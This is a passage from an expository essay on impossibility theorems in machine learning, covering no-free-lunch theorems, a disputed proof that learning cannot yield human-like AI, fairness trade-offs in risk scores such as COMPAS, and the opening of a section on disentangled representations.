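This explains why Wolpert is unimpressed by appeals to simplicity. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) answered the theorem with the formal version of Occam's razor that Goldblum and colleagues later used. Wolpert responds that they simply assume a distribution that favours short programs and then find that some algorithms do better under it, which is consistent with the theorem. This response applies less to Goldblum and colleagues, because they measured real data instead of only assuming a distribution. Like any measurements, theirs can't prove that future data will be like today's.

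Wolpert also objects to how people use guarantees like the one above. These guarantees usually count errors on all inputs, including ones the learner has already seen, and average over possible training sets while holding the true function fixed. In practice, a user knows the training set but not the function. To predict anything about unseen inputs from such a guarantee and that training set, the user must assume something about which functions are likely.

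Wolpert and the critics all accept the proofs and agree that success depends on a match between the learner and the problems. They disagree about what a researcher needs before using a standard method. Wolpert asks for an argument about the distribution of problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald ask only for reasons to think the model suits the case at hand, and Goldblum and colleagues think there is already enough evidence for a general preference for simplicity. Two methods can have equal averages even if one wins by a large margin on a few problems and loses by small margins on many, and Wolpert speculates that a difference of this kind might eventually justify cross-validation.

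### A slogan and its uses

The theorems quickly became famous. By Wolpert's count, the 1997 paper on search had more than 10,000 citations by the summer of 2020, and one survey of learning theory ranked the theorems on supervised learning "among the most important theorems in statistical learning". People often drew from them the advice that no algorithm is best for every problem, so each problem needs its own.

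People who build learners moved in the opposite direction. In the history that Goldblum and colleagues give, separate hand-designed methods for text and for images gave way to a few kinds of neural network, and then increasingly to transformers for text, images and tables. This trend goes against the advice but is consistent with the theorems, which allow one learner to do well on every problem anyone cares about as long as it does badly on others. It is hard to find any sign that the theorems changed how people build learners, and Tom Mitchell had already argued in 1980 that learners need inductive bias. Researchers seem to have had a good reason not to change their practice, since they were choosing between designs by testing them on held-out data from problems they cared about, and the theorems gave them no better way to choose.

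The theorems had more effect on what people say about search. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) discusses metaheuristics, general-purpose search procedures that often imitate natural processes such as evolution or swarming. Before the theorems, some researchers in this field hoped for a robust algorithm that would beat random search on all problems. McDermott says that anyone who claimed to have one today would look like a crank, as the inventor of a perpetual-motion machine does in physics. The theorems did correct a mistake here, which is an example of reframing, but the claim they ruled out mattered little in practice.

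McDermott also documents a less useful effect. After 1997, many papers that had no use for the theorem cited it in their introductions, perhaps because their authors expected a reviewer to bring it up. One highly cited paper reports that its new algorithm did well in tests, and adds that by the theorem it "must have equal performance as the others on average" but can beat them all on the right type of problem. One could write much the same about almost any algorithm, good or bad. McDermott thinks the habit does harm when the algorithm is one that other critics had already attacked as an old idea disguised by a far-fetched metaphor from nature. People who publish such algorithms sometimes cite the theorem to appear respectable, McDermott suggests, and reviewers who raise it needlessly give them a reason to.

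McDermott's evidence shows that authors used the theorem to make new algorithms look respectable, but not that anyone invented an algorithm because of it. For the metaphor-based algorithms, the evidence consists of four examples.

Other researchers treated the theorem as something experiments could confirm. One group compared algorithms in 42 traffic-simulation experiments, found that different ones won in different cases, and claimed that this proved the theorem in their field. But the theorem is already proved mathematically, and it concerns sets of problems so large that 42 experiments have no bearing on it. *Social Algorithms* (2018) is more careful, repeating that no algorithm can be the most efficient for all types of problem but adding that the theorem's conditions may not hold for real algorithms and that free lunches can exist on a limited set of problems. It also reports that almost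 all papers comparing algorithms use only a few of them, usually on fewer than 100 test problems. So researchers in this field also kept ranking algorithms by experiment, as they would have without the theorem.

### A proof that learning cannot produce human-like AI

A more recent theorem has a similar gap between its assumptions and the case people care about. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that creating human-like or human-level AI by learning from data is practically impossible. Their main worry is that cognitive scientists will mistake engineered systems for models of the mind. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so they don't dispute that a program could behave like a person, but they claim that nobody can find such a program in a realistic amount of time.

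Dr Ingenia is an imaginary engineer who works under ideal conditions. She can draw perfect examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method that exists or ever will. The finished program has to fit within a given amount of memory. The method succeeds if, with some reasonable probability, it yields a program that picks a human behaviour slightly more often than chance would.

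The proof starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022, so almost all computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve it. The problem is to look at a stream of inputs labelled 0 or 1 and decide whether a small, efficient program predicts every label or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Suppose that Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. One could give it the labelled stream as if the inputs were situations and the labels were behaviours, test the resulting program on fresh examples, and repeat this enough times. If any of the programs beat chance, the labels would be predictable, and if none did, they almost certainly wouldn't be. That would solve Hirahara's problem efficiently, which is supposed to be impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr Ingenia's method cannot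 exist. They infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", and that anyone who finds such a system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the step in which Dr Ingenia's method receives the labelled stream. The method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but Hirahara's stream can come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could work on human behaviour and still fail on that stream. The contradiction arises only if the method must work whatever the source. The appendix to the original paper does require this, but the theorem then shows only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

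Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would prove that learnable tasks are intractable. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012. The proof would apply equally to telling dark pictures from bright ones, which is trivially easy to learn. The argument is like calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its type are hard in the worst case.

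Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, since Dr Ingenia has perfect data and only has to beat chance. Guerzhoy points out that they also made the task harder, because the method has to cope with every possible source. Requiring so little makes their conclusion less plausible for real human behaviour. People usually answer a greeting with a greeting. If greetings are a reasonable share of the situations, a program that gets only those right beats chance by a good margin, at least when there are many possible behaviours and few suitable ones. A theorem that ruled out even this much for human data would conflict with everyday experience, which suggests that it is about something other than human data.

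A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and would have to deal with the possibility that some learner has the right inductive bias for it. Guerzhoy considers the argument that people can carry out any algorithm and that some algorithms have outputs no learner could predict. But people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper. Learning may become easy if the data include the written steps, and removing them makes the task artificial, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning can produce human-like AI, only that this proof leaves the question open.

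### When the reply is an excuse

Guerzhoy's reply is legitimate because it identifies the assumption that fails and gives examples where applying the theorem in the same way would be clearly wrong. The best replies to the search theorem are equally specific. One concerns the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. Shuffling the lengths among the possible tours usually gives an assignment of lengths that no set of cities could produce, so the set of these problems is not closed under permutation and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

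An argument based only on the rarity of the theorem's conditions is much weaker. Igel and Toussaint calculated that closed sets are a negligible share of all possible sets of problems, and took this as a sign that the theorem seldom matters. McDermott agrees that researchers can usually ignore the theorem, but rejects this argument. Nobody picks their problems at random from all possible sets, and if they did, any particular set would be very improbable. The calculation treats every mathematical possibility as equally likely, which is the same mistake that critics had found in Wolpert's average.

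Sometimes the bad case is the problem a person needs to solve. Someone trying to predict the output of a cryptographic function cannot reply that most data have structure, because people design these functions to hide it. The perceptron's builders could not set aside the theorem about connectedness by saying that real images aren't arbitrary, because they wanted a machine that could see which parts of an image belong together. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an entry in an online reference work, defends the reply that the real universe is a special case, but notes that the second law of thermodynamics is also a kind of no-free-lunch theorem and does forbid perpetual motion in our universe.

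The same entry argues that no such theorem can rule out machine intelligence in general, because human brains already work. This is a good answer to anyone who says that an intelligent machine cannot exist, but not to van Rooij and colleagues, who grant that a suitable program exists and deny only that anyone can find it in time. Guerzhoy's objection does answer that claim.

People who cite a theorem can make the opposite mistake and keep relying on it after admitting that its assumptions fail. McDermott describes two researchers who accepted that real problems have helpful structure, but still took the search theorem to show that an algorithm good at all of them was "probably impossible". A theorem whose assumptions fail is no evidence for its conclusion, which then needs separate support. The hope that a learner will succeed needs separate support too. Someone with good grounds for setting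 the theorem aside still has to test the learner on new data, and if Wolpert is right, even trusting that test depends on an assumption that nobody has yet written down.

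## The view that a theorem forces a choice between requirements: fairness criteria

Researchers could set the no-free-lunch theorems aside because real problems do not resemble an even average over all possible ones. The theorems about fair risk scores are harder to dismiss because they assume only that two groups have some outcome at different rates and that nobody can predict it perfectly. Both assumptions usually hold for crime, illness and unpaid debt. Researchers usually conclude that anyone who builds or uses a risk score has to decide which kind of fairness to give up.

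### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. American judges use tools like it when deciding whether to release someone before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published a study of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and nearly half of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

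Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants with that rating reoffended. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica, pointed out that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed about 6,000 of the same records and found that each side's figures were correct. The scores were roughly calibrated, and high-risk ratings were about equally reliable for both groups at cutoffs of 4 or higher. Error rates differed between the groups across the whole range of cutoffs. The gap was still large at 7, the cutoff preferred by critics who had called ProPublica's too low.

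Both sides relied on official records of reoffending. If the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same behaviour, all of these figures are distorted.

### Why the measures conflict

The dispute involves four quantities, which anyone can calculate separately for each group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend. Northpointe wanted this to be equal across groups, a criterion known as predictive parity.
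- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend but have a high-risk rating.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders who have a low-risk rating. ProPublica's complaint was that FPR and FNR were unequal.

A group of *N* people contains *pN* reoffenders, and the tool correctly rates (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them as high risk. It also wrongly rates FPR × (1 − *p*)*N* other people as high risk. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong high-risk ratings to right ones is (1 − PPV) to PPV, so

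FPR × (1 − *p*) = (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) × *p*

Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives the equation in Chouldechova's paper:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so a difference in base rates becomes a difference in false positive rates. For example, a tool might have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both of these groups:

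| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone with a high-risk rating | 500 | 300 |
| High-risk rating but no reoffence | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

In each group, 30% of the high-risk ratings are wrong. But Group A has more of these ratings and fewer people who do not reoffend, so a person in Group A who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk as one in Group B. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A tool whose high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups was therefore bound to have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

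*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar theorem about the scores themselves, without any cutoff. It considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

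Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short proof. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let *a* be the average score of people who do not reoffend, which would ideally be 0, and let *b* be how far the average score of reoffenders falls short of 1. Then *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *p*, which simplifies to

*b* = (1 − *p*)/*p* × *a*

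With a base rate of 50%, *b* equals *a*. With a base rate of 30%, *b* is 2.33 times *a*. Two groups with these base rates can therefore have the same *a* and *b* only if both values are zero, which means perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the conflict disappears, and even a useless score that gives everybody the base rate meets all three conditions.

Chouldechova's equation has the same two exceptions and a third, which is a PPV of 1. The false positive rate is then zero in both groups, no matter how many reoffenders the tool misses. This exception rarely helps much, because a tool usually has to give very few high-risk ratings to avoid ever giving a wrong one.

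Both theorems hold however the scores or ratings are produced, so they apply to a judge's estimates as much as to a computer's. Test designers had already found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once.

### Choosing one criterion

Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend which condition to drop. Pleiss and colleagues looked for a compromise that keeps calibration and equalises only one kind of error, but they were unhappy with the result.

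To illustrate their method, suppose that Groups A and B have base rates of 50% and 30%, that both groups' scores are calibrated, and that people who do not reoffend have an average score of 25% in Group A and 15% in Group B. If nobody can improve Group A's scores, the only way to equalize these averages is to make Group B's scores worse. The method picks members of Group B at random and replaces their scores with 30%, the group's base rate. This preserves calibration because 30% of randomly chosen members reoffend.

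To bring Group B's average up to 25%, the method has to discard the scores of two thirds of the group. Nobody in Group A benefits. The other kind of error also becomes more unequal. Before the change, reoffenders' scores fell short of 100% by an average of 25 points in Group A and 35 in Group B. Afterward, Group B's shortfall rises to 58 points.

Pleiss and colleagues proved that no calibrated method achieves this equality with fewer errors. They expected most practitioners to object to discarding predictions at random, especially in medicine or criminal justice, and suggested it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both.

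Choosing equal error rates can also reduce public safety. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, used the Broward County data to show that the trade-off between public safety and common fairness criteria can be large.

Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Impossibility*, report that the theorems led many researchers to pick a single definition of fairness and design models to meet it. They found no earlier paper that directly tried to balance equal error rates against equally reliable predictions, although suitable methods existed, and they suspect the theorems were the reason. If so, researchers took a proof that the two criteria cannot both be met perfectly as a reason not to try to meet both reasonably well. Gultchin and colleagues also worry that a developer could advertise whichever criterion a model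 meets while it does badly on the rest.

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, object to dropping any criterion. They argue that each one represents a view of fairness that some people hold, so removing it from an evaluation excludes those people's view. They would keep the conflicting measures and set a tolerance for each. This is a good argument for reporting several measures, but somebody still has to set the tolerances, and giving one measure a looser tolerance than another is also a choice between them.

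### Whether the criteria measure fairness

Several philosophers have argued that some of the criteria have little to do with fairness, which would make the theorems matter less. Brian Hedden's argument uses people who will each flip a coin with a known bias. For example, there might be two rooms of 100 people. In Room 1, 80 people have coins that land heads 75% of the time, and 20 have coins that land heads 25% of the time. In Room 2, 20 people have 75% coins and 80 have 25% coins. A forecaster who knows each coin's bias predicts heads for everyone with a 75% coin and tails for everyone else.

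About 35 people in Room 1 will get tails, and the forecaster will have wrongly predicted heads for 20 of them, a false positive rate of 57%. In Room 2, about 65 will get tails, and the forecaster will have wrongly predicted heads for 5 of them, or 8%. The forecaster judges everyone by their own coin, and it is hard to see what could be unfair about that. So unequal error rates do not by themselves prove unfairness.

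The example is persuasive partly because the coins' biases are given and nobody is responsible for them. A defendant's recorded history, by contrast, depends partly on where the police patrol and whom they stop. The argument shows that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness in every conceivable case, but a large gap may still be harmful in a real court.

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, compare Hedden's argument with that of the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. Hellman holds that predictive accuracy mainly concerns what to believe, whereas error rates bear on how to act. She thinks a gap in error rates matters if it means that a court gives different relative weight, depending on a person's group, to the harms of wrongly punishing and wrongly releasing them. Her position is compatible with Hedden's because she does not claim that fairness always requires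 equal error rates.

Loi and Heitz reach a similar conclusion about calibration. They define unfairness as a kind of wrongful discrimination, which involves treating members of a social group worse because they belong to it. They describe a recommendation system that is unfair by this definition because its uncalibrated scores leave one group worse off. In a second example, a decision-maker also uses uncalibrated scores, but the error rates are equal and neither group is worse off. Loi and Heitz conclude that an argument for a criterion in one setting does not carry over to another. Chouldechova makes the related point that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

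### Settling for near-equality

Both theorems, in their main form, concern exact equality, which few people demand in practice. A 10-point difference in base rates shows how much a relaxation can help. Group A has a base rate of 50% and Group B has one of 40%:

| | Group A | Group B, equal PPV and FNR | Group B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| FNR | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| FPR | 30% | 20% | 26.9% |
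| Reoffenders among people with a low-risk rating | 30% | 20% | 18.6% |

When the two groups have equal PPV and FNR, their false positive rates differ by 10 points. If Group B's PPV and FNR each fall by 5 points, that gap shrinks to about 3 points. The groups then differ by at most 5 points on each of the three measures, which many people would consider close enough.

The adjustment gives Group B more high-risk ratings, including about 42 more wrong ones per 1,000 people, and does not improve Group A's error rates. One could also give Group A fewer high-risk ratings, which would lower its false positive rate but miss more reoffenders. Using a different cutoff for each group would do either, but people with the same score would then get different ratings because of their group. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) describes this as a general conflict,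 in which reducing unequal outcomes can require unequal treatment.

The last row of the table shows another drawback of the adjustment. A low-risk rating already meant different things in the two groups, and the adjustment widens that gap slightly, from 10 points to 11. Predictive parity covers only high-risk ratings, so a tool can come close to meeting all three standard measures while its low-risk ratings remain unequal.

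In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) examined when fairness measures can be nearly equal across two groups. They used a computer to list combinations of positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate on a fine grid, and to count those in which each measure differed between the groups by no more than a set tolerance. With no tolerance, solutions existed only when the base rates were equal. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, there were many solutions as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart, especially when both were near 50%. There were also more solutions when predictions were better.

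They derived an exact formula for a version with overall accuracy in place of PPV. If *t* is the tolerance and *g* is the gap in base rates, the share of all pairs of false positive and false negative rates that can work is

4*t*/*g* − 4*t*²/*g*²

When base rates differ by 20 points, 75% of the pairs are workable with a tolerance of 5 points, and 19% with a tolerance of 1 point. But equal accuracy is easier to achieve than equal PPV. A tool that is wrong equally often about reoffenders and everyone else has the same accuracy whatever the base rate, so this version has exact solutions that Chouldechova's does not.

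Bell and colleagues then examined five real datasets, covering Ukrainian school examinations, Portuguese students, Taiwanese loans, diabetes risk in Bangladesh and an American census survey. In each, they looked for a selection of a given number of people that would nearly equalise all three measures without lowering PPV. They tried 32 combinations of a prediction task and a way of grouping people, and found such a selection in 29.

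This result is weaker than it sounds because the computer searched for these selections using the true outcomes, which nobody has when making a prediction. The researchers argue that if a suitable selection exists, so does a model that would make it, but the model could be just a list of the right people. They leave open how to find a usable one.

Some of the successes also come from selecting very few people. Although 90% of the women and 45% of the men in the diabetes data had the outcome, suitable selections existed if the tool picked only 5% to 10% of people. A tool that picked 5% of people, and was wrong about 30% of those it picked, would miss about 94% of those at risk. Both groups then have very high false negative rates and very low false positive rates, so the groups' rates are bound to be similar. This may be acceptable if a clinic has only a few places to offer, but it is a poor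 example of fairness in identifying who is ill.

COMPAS is a harder test than most of Bell and colleagues' tasks, but near-equality is possible there too, in a sense. If the court ignored a random 35% of the high-risk ratings for Black defendants, their false positive rate would fall from 45% to 29%, compared with 23% for white defendants. Their false negative rate would rise from 28% to 53%, compared with nearly half for white defendants. PPV would stay at about 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. All three gaps would be under 6 points.

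For every 1,000 Black defendants, ignoring ratings at random would mean about 77 fewer people wrongly rated high-risk but nearly 130 more reoffenders rated low-risk. About 44% of the Black defendants rated low-risk would go on to reoffend, compared with 29% of the white defendants rated low-risk. A judge who knew this would have reason to trust the rating less for Black defendants, which is the problem calibration is supposed to prevent. Raising the cutoff for Black defendants would be more sensible, but it would also move reoffenders into the low-risk category.

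### How near is near enough

Kleinberg and colleagues had already considered approximate fairness, and their result sounds much less hopeful than Bell and colleagues'. They proved that if a score nearly meets all three of their conditions, then either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. This does not contradict the work on near-equality, because their theorem does not specify how close counts as "nearly".

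For a perfectly calibrated score, one can work out the answer from the relation between *a* and *b* above. Let *p* be the higher base rate and *q* the lower one, and suppose that neither average score may differ between the groups by more than *t*. In the group with the lower base rate, people who do not reoffend can then have an average score of at most

*t* × *q*/(*p* − *q*)

A low value means that the score has to separate reoffenders from other people very well. With base rates of 50% and 40%, the requirements for the group with the lower rate are:

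| Tolerance | Average score of people who do not reoffend | Average score of reoffenders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | at most 4% | at least 94% |
| 5 points | at most 20% | at least 70% |
| 10 points | at most 40% | at least 40% |

A tolerance of 1 point requires almost perfect prediction, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem would suggest. Even a score that gives everyone their group's base rate would meet a tolerance of 10 points. How strict a tolerance is depends on its size relative to the gap in base rates. A 5-point tolerance is loose when base rates differ by 4 points, as they do for several of Bell and colleagues' tasks, and strict when they differ by 20.

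Gultchin and colleagues proved a version of the approximate theorem that is easier to interpret. It requires both error rates, and the reliability of both high-risk and low-risk ratings, to be nearly equal across groups. Unless the base rates are also nearly equal, a tool that meets these requirements must have low error rates and reliable ratings in every group. The only exception is a tool that is almost always wrong, which would be a good tool if its users reversed its answers. The COMPAS example above falls outside this result only because it leaves out the low-risk ratings.

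They also trained models to do as well as possible on both kinds of fairness, by penalising whichever violation was larger at the time. On four datasets, including COMPAS, these models often balanced accuracy and the two kinds of fairness better than existing methods did. Bell and colleagues' selections, by contrast, were not trained models. The experiments show that researchers who aimed at a single criterion had been giving up more of the others than necessary, but a better balance can still leave substantial gaps.

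### Separating scores from decisions

In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Reich and Vijaykumar found a way to have both calibration and equal error rates, by requiring calibration only of the score and equal error rates only of the decision based on it. Kleinberg and colleagues, by contrast, impose all of their conditions on the score, and Chouldechova imposes all of hers on the high-risk and low-risk ratings.

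In the earlier example, Groups A and B have base rates of 50% and 30%. If a decision rule has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups, 78% of people rated high-risk in Group A reoffend, compared with 60% in Group B. Among people rated low-risk, the figures are 27% and 14%. If these four percentages are used as the scores, they are calibrated by construction, and a judge who applies a single cutoff of 55% to everyone will reproduce the rule's decisions, which have equal error rates in both groups.

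This works only if the cutoff falls between the high and low scores in both groups. Reich and Vijaykumar give the exact condition, which is easier to meet when the data are more informative. They applied the method to the COMPAS scores with a cutoff of 54% and removed the difference in error rates between Black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated.

In one lending example, researchers tried to predict which people would keep up with their bills, and required that reliable payers have the same chance of a loan whether they had more or less education. This requirement raised the lender's losses by about 3% compared with the most accurate predictions. Leaving sensitive information out of the data, a common way of trying to be fair, raised losses by about 14% and lowered both groups' chances of a loan.

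The method still fails predictive parity, because a high-risk rating in the example means a 78% chance of reoffending in one group and 60% in the other. It therefore meets the criteria that ProPublica and Flores and colleagues used in the 2016 dispute, but not Northpointe's. It also changes some people's scores at random, so it is open to the objection that Pleiss and colleagues raised against their own method. Even so, it shows that calibration and equal error rates conflict only if both apply to the same output. People had commonly misread the theorems as showing that the two are incompatible altogether.

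### Changing the situation

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that the dilemma comes from looking at one decision in isolation. The theorems take the groups' base rates as given and leave out what happens to people after the decision. Green wants reformers to address the social conditions that make base rates differ and to reduce the harm that a bad score can do.

A simple calculation in Chouldechova's paper supports the second part. Suppose a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a defendant's penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalties of the two groups then differ by that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With rates of 30% and 12.9% and an extra penalty of ten months, members of Group A who do not reoffend serve 1.7 months more on average. Halving the extra penalty halves the difference without any change to the score.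 If the rating leads to help instead of punishment, a false positive may be an advantage. American federal courts have a risk tool intended to guide efforts to reduce reoffending, so a high score there can bring extra support.

Patty and Penn give an example of a disparity whose cause lies outside the decision. In 2020, households in Chicago's majority-Black ZIP codes received traffic-camera tickets at more than three times the rate of those in majority-white ZIP codes. The cameras do not detect race, and the disparity arguably comes from differences in speed limits and driving conditions across the city. Removing the cameras might reduce the disparity in fines, but Black residents were also twice as likely as white residents to die in traffic accidents. Safer roads could reduce both disparities, which no adjustment to the cameras' error rates would do.

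Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, turn part of this idea into a theorem. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, knowing that an imperfect classifier will judge them. Compliance has a cost that varies from person to person. A favourable judgement has a reward, *r*, which Penn and Patty call the stakes. If TPR is the chance that someone who complies gets a favourable judgement, and FPR is the chance that someone who does not comply gets one anyway, a person complies when

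cost ≤ *r* × (TPR − FPR)

The base rate of compliance therefore depends on the classifier and the stakes. An institution can first equalise the error rates, using some randomisation, and then adjust the stakes for each group until the groups comply at the same rate. Once the base rates are equal, error rates and predictive values can both be equal across groups.

Suppose that TPR − FPR is 0.5 and that costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in one group and on 1 in the other. With a reward of 2 for everyone, 84% of the first group complies but only 50% of the second. Doubling the second group's reward raises its compliance to 84%. This removes the statistical conflict, but people now get different rewards for the same judgement because of their group. Penn and Patty prove that removing the conflict requires unequal rewards whenever one group's costs are higher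 across the whole distribution, as they are here. If the cost curves cross at a suitable point, equal rewards can be enough.

Some institutions already do something similar, for example by scaling fines to income. But the model requires people to anticipate the classifier and change their behaviour, and Penn and Patty say it does not fit fixed facts such as past criminal history or a medical diagnosis. The model is also theoretical, with no data on whether people would respond this way. It shows that policy could aim for equal base rates, but doing so would introduce a new kind of unequal treatment.

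### A theorem about checklists

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another. This casts doubt on all attempts to define fairness by a list of statistical tests. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds even when the base rates are equal.

Each criterion compares an average between the groups, and a finite number of averages can match while the groups still differ. For example, if everyone in one group scores 50, while half of the other group scores 0 and half scores 100, both groups average 50. Comparing how spread out the scores are would reveal this difference, but two other groups could match on both measures and differ in some third way.

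This is a worst-case claim, and it counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness. A criterion that detects a difference in average height between men and women, for example, does not necessarily reveal injustice. The researchers' own experiments also suggest that the remaining differences can be small. They calculated which criteria would detect the most difference, and in the COMPAS data the first two left a difference too small to measure. However, those two are abstract mathematical combinations of the data that an auditor would not normally use as tests.

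Another of their results supports the point about tolerances. It concerns equal error rates together with equal selection rates, the requirement that a tool select the same share of each group. For a yes-or-no decision,

TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in selection rates + gap in error rates) / gap in base rates

where TPR is the share of positive cases that the tool identifies, and the gap in error rates is the larger of the two. The left side measures how informative the decision is. As in the table of tolerances above, the amount of unfairness a useful tool needs is proportional to the difference in base rates. Matsui Smola and Smola describe this as a budget, and recommend spending it on the criteria that matter most to the people the model affects.

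### Which response the evidence favours

The case for near-equality is strongest when base rates are close or predictions are good. Many tasks meet one of these conditions; in most of Bell and colleagues' comparisons between men and women, for example, the base rates differed by less than 5 percentage points. An evaluator who assumes in such a case that they must drop one criterion has misread the theorems and may give up a kind of fairness unnecessarily.

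COMPAS is different, because the base rates were 12 percentage points apart and the tool missed nearly half of the white reoffenders. Nobody has made its ratings nearly equal in every respect, and Gultchin and colleagues' theorem implies that nobody can without much better predictions. Each of the methods that come closest leaves out something one side of the dispute cared about. People who use a tool like this therefore have to choose, but their options include partial combinations of criteria as well as single ones.

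The philosophers' arguments suggest that this choice should depend on how the score is used. If a judge treats it as one piece of evidence about a defendant, calibration is hard to give up, because without it the judge has a reason to interpret the same score differently for Black and white defendants. If a high-risk rating leads almost automatically to detention, the false positive rate matters more, because it is the chance that someone who would not have reoffended goes to jail.

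Changing the consequences of a rating has less research behind it, but part of the case for doing so doesn't depend on research. Reducing the penalty for a high-risk rating reduces the harm from unequal false positives whichever criterion the score meets, although it may also mean detaining fewer of the people who would have reoffended. Closing the gap in base rates would remove the conflict between the criteria, but none of these researchers has shown how to do that for reoffending.

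## The view that a theorem names a missing assumption: disentangled representations

A proof that a goal is impossible under certain assumptions can also help researchers see what they would need to add. In 2019 a group of researchers proved that nobody can recover the hidden factors behind a set of unlabelled images, such as an object's shape and colour, from the images alone. Many researchers responded by looking for extra information that would make recovery possible, and they found several kinds that are sufficient in theory. It is less clear whether the resulting methods work on data their inventors did not create.

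### Factors behind the images

Suppose a program draws a white square on a black background, varying only the square's size and horizontal position. Each picture may have thousands of pixels, but two numbers are enough to describe it. A researcher who has only the pictures would like to turn each one into a disentangled representation, which here means one number that depends only on size and another that depends only on position. Researchers hoped to do the same for photographs, with separate coordinates for factors such as pose and lighting. They expected such representations to be easier to interpret and to let other programs learn from fewer examples. Labelling the factors by hand is expensive, and for some data nobody knows what the factors are, so the most attractive methods used no labels.

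Most of these methods were versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which has two networks. An encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, with some random noise, and a decoder reconstructs the image from those numbers. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and also pushes the numbers towards a simple distribution in which they are independent of each other. The β-VAE, introduced in 2017, puts more weight on matching this distribution, and later versions penalise dependence more directly. Researchers reasoned that if factors such as size and position vary independently, independent numbers should correspond to them.

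### A rotation that leaves no trace

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independent coordinates need not line up with the factors at all. The argument is simplest when both factors follow a bell curve. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be independent scores with mean 0 and variance 1, which the drawing program converts into a size and a position. Now define two new scores:

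*u* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2

*v* = (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2

On a graph of *z*₁ against *z*₂, these are the same points measured along axes turned by 45 degrees. A high *u* means a large square towards the right, and a high *v* means a small square towards the right.

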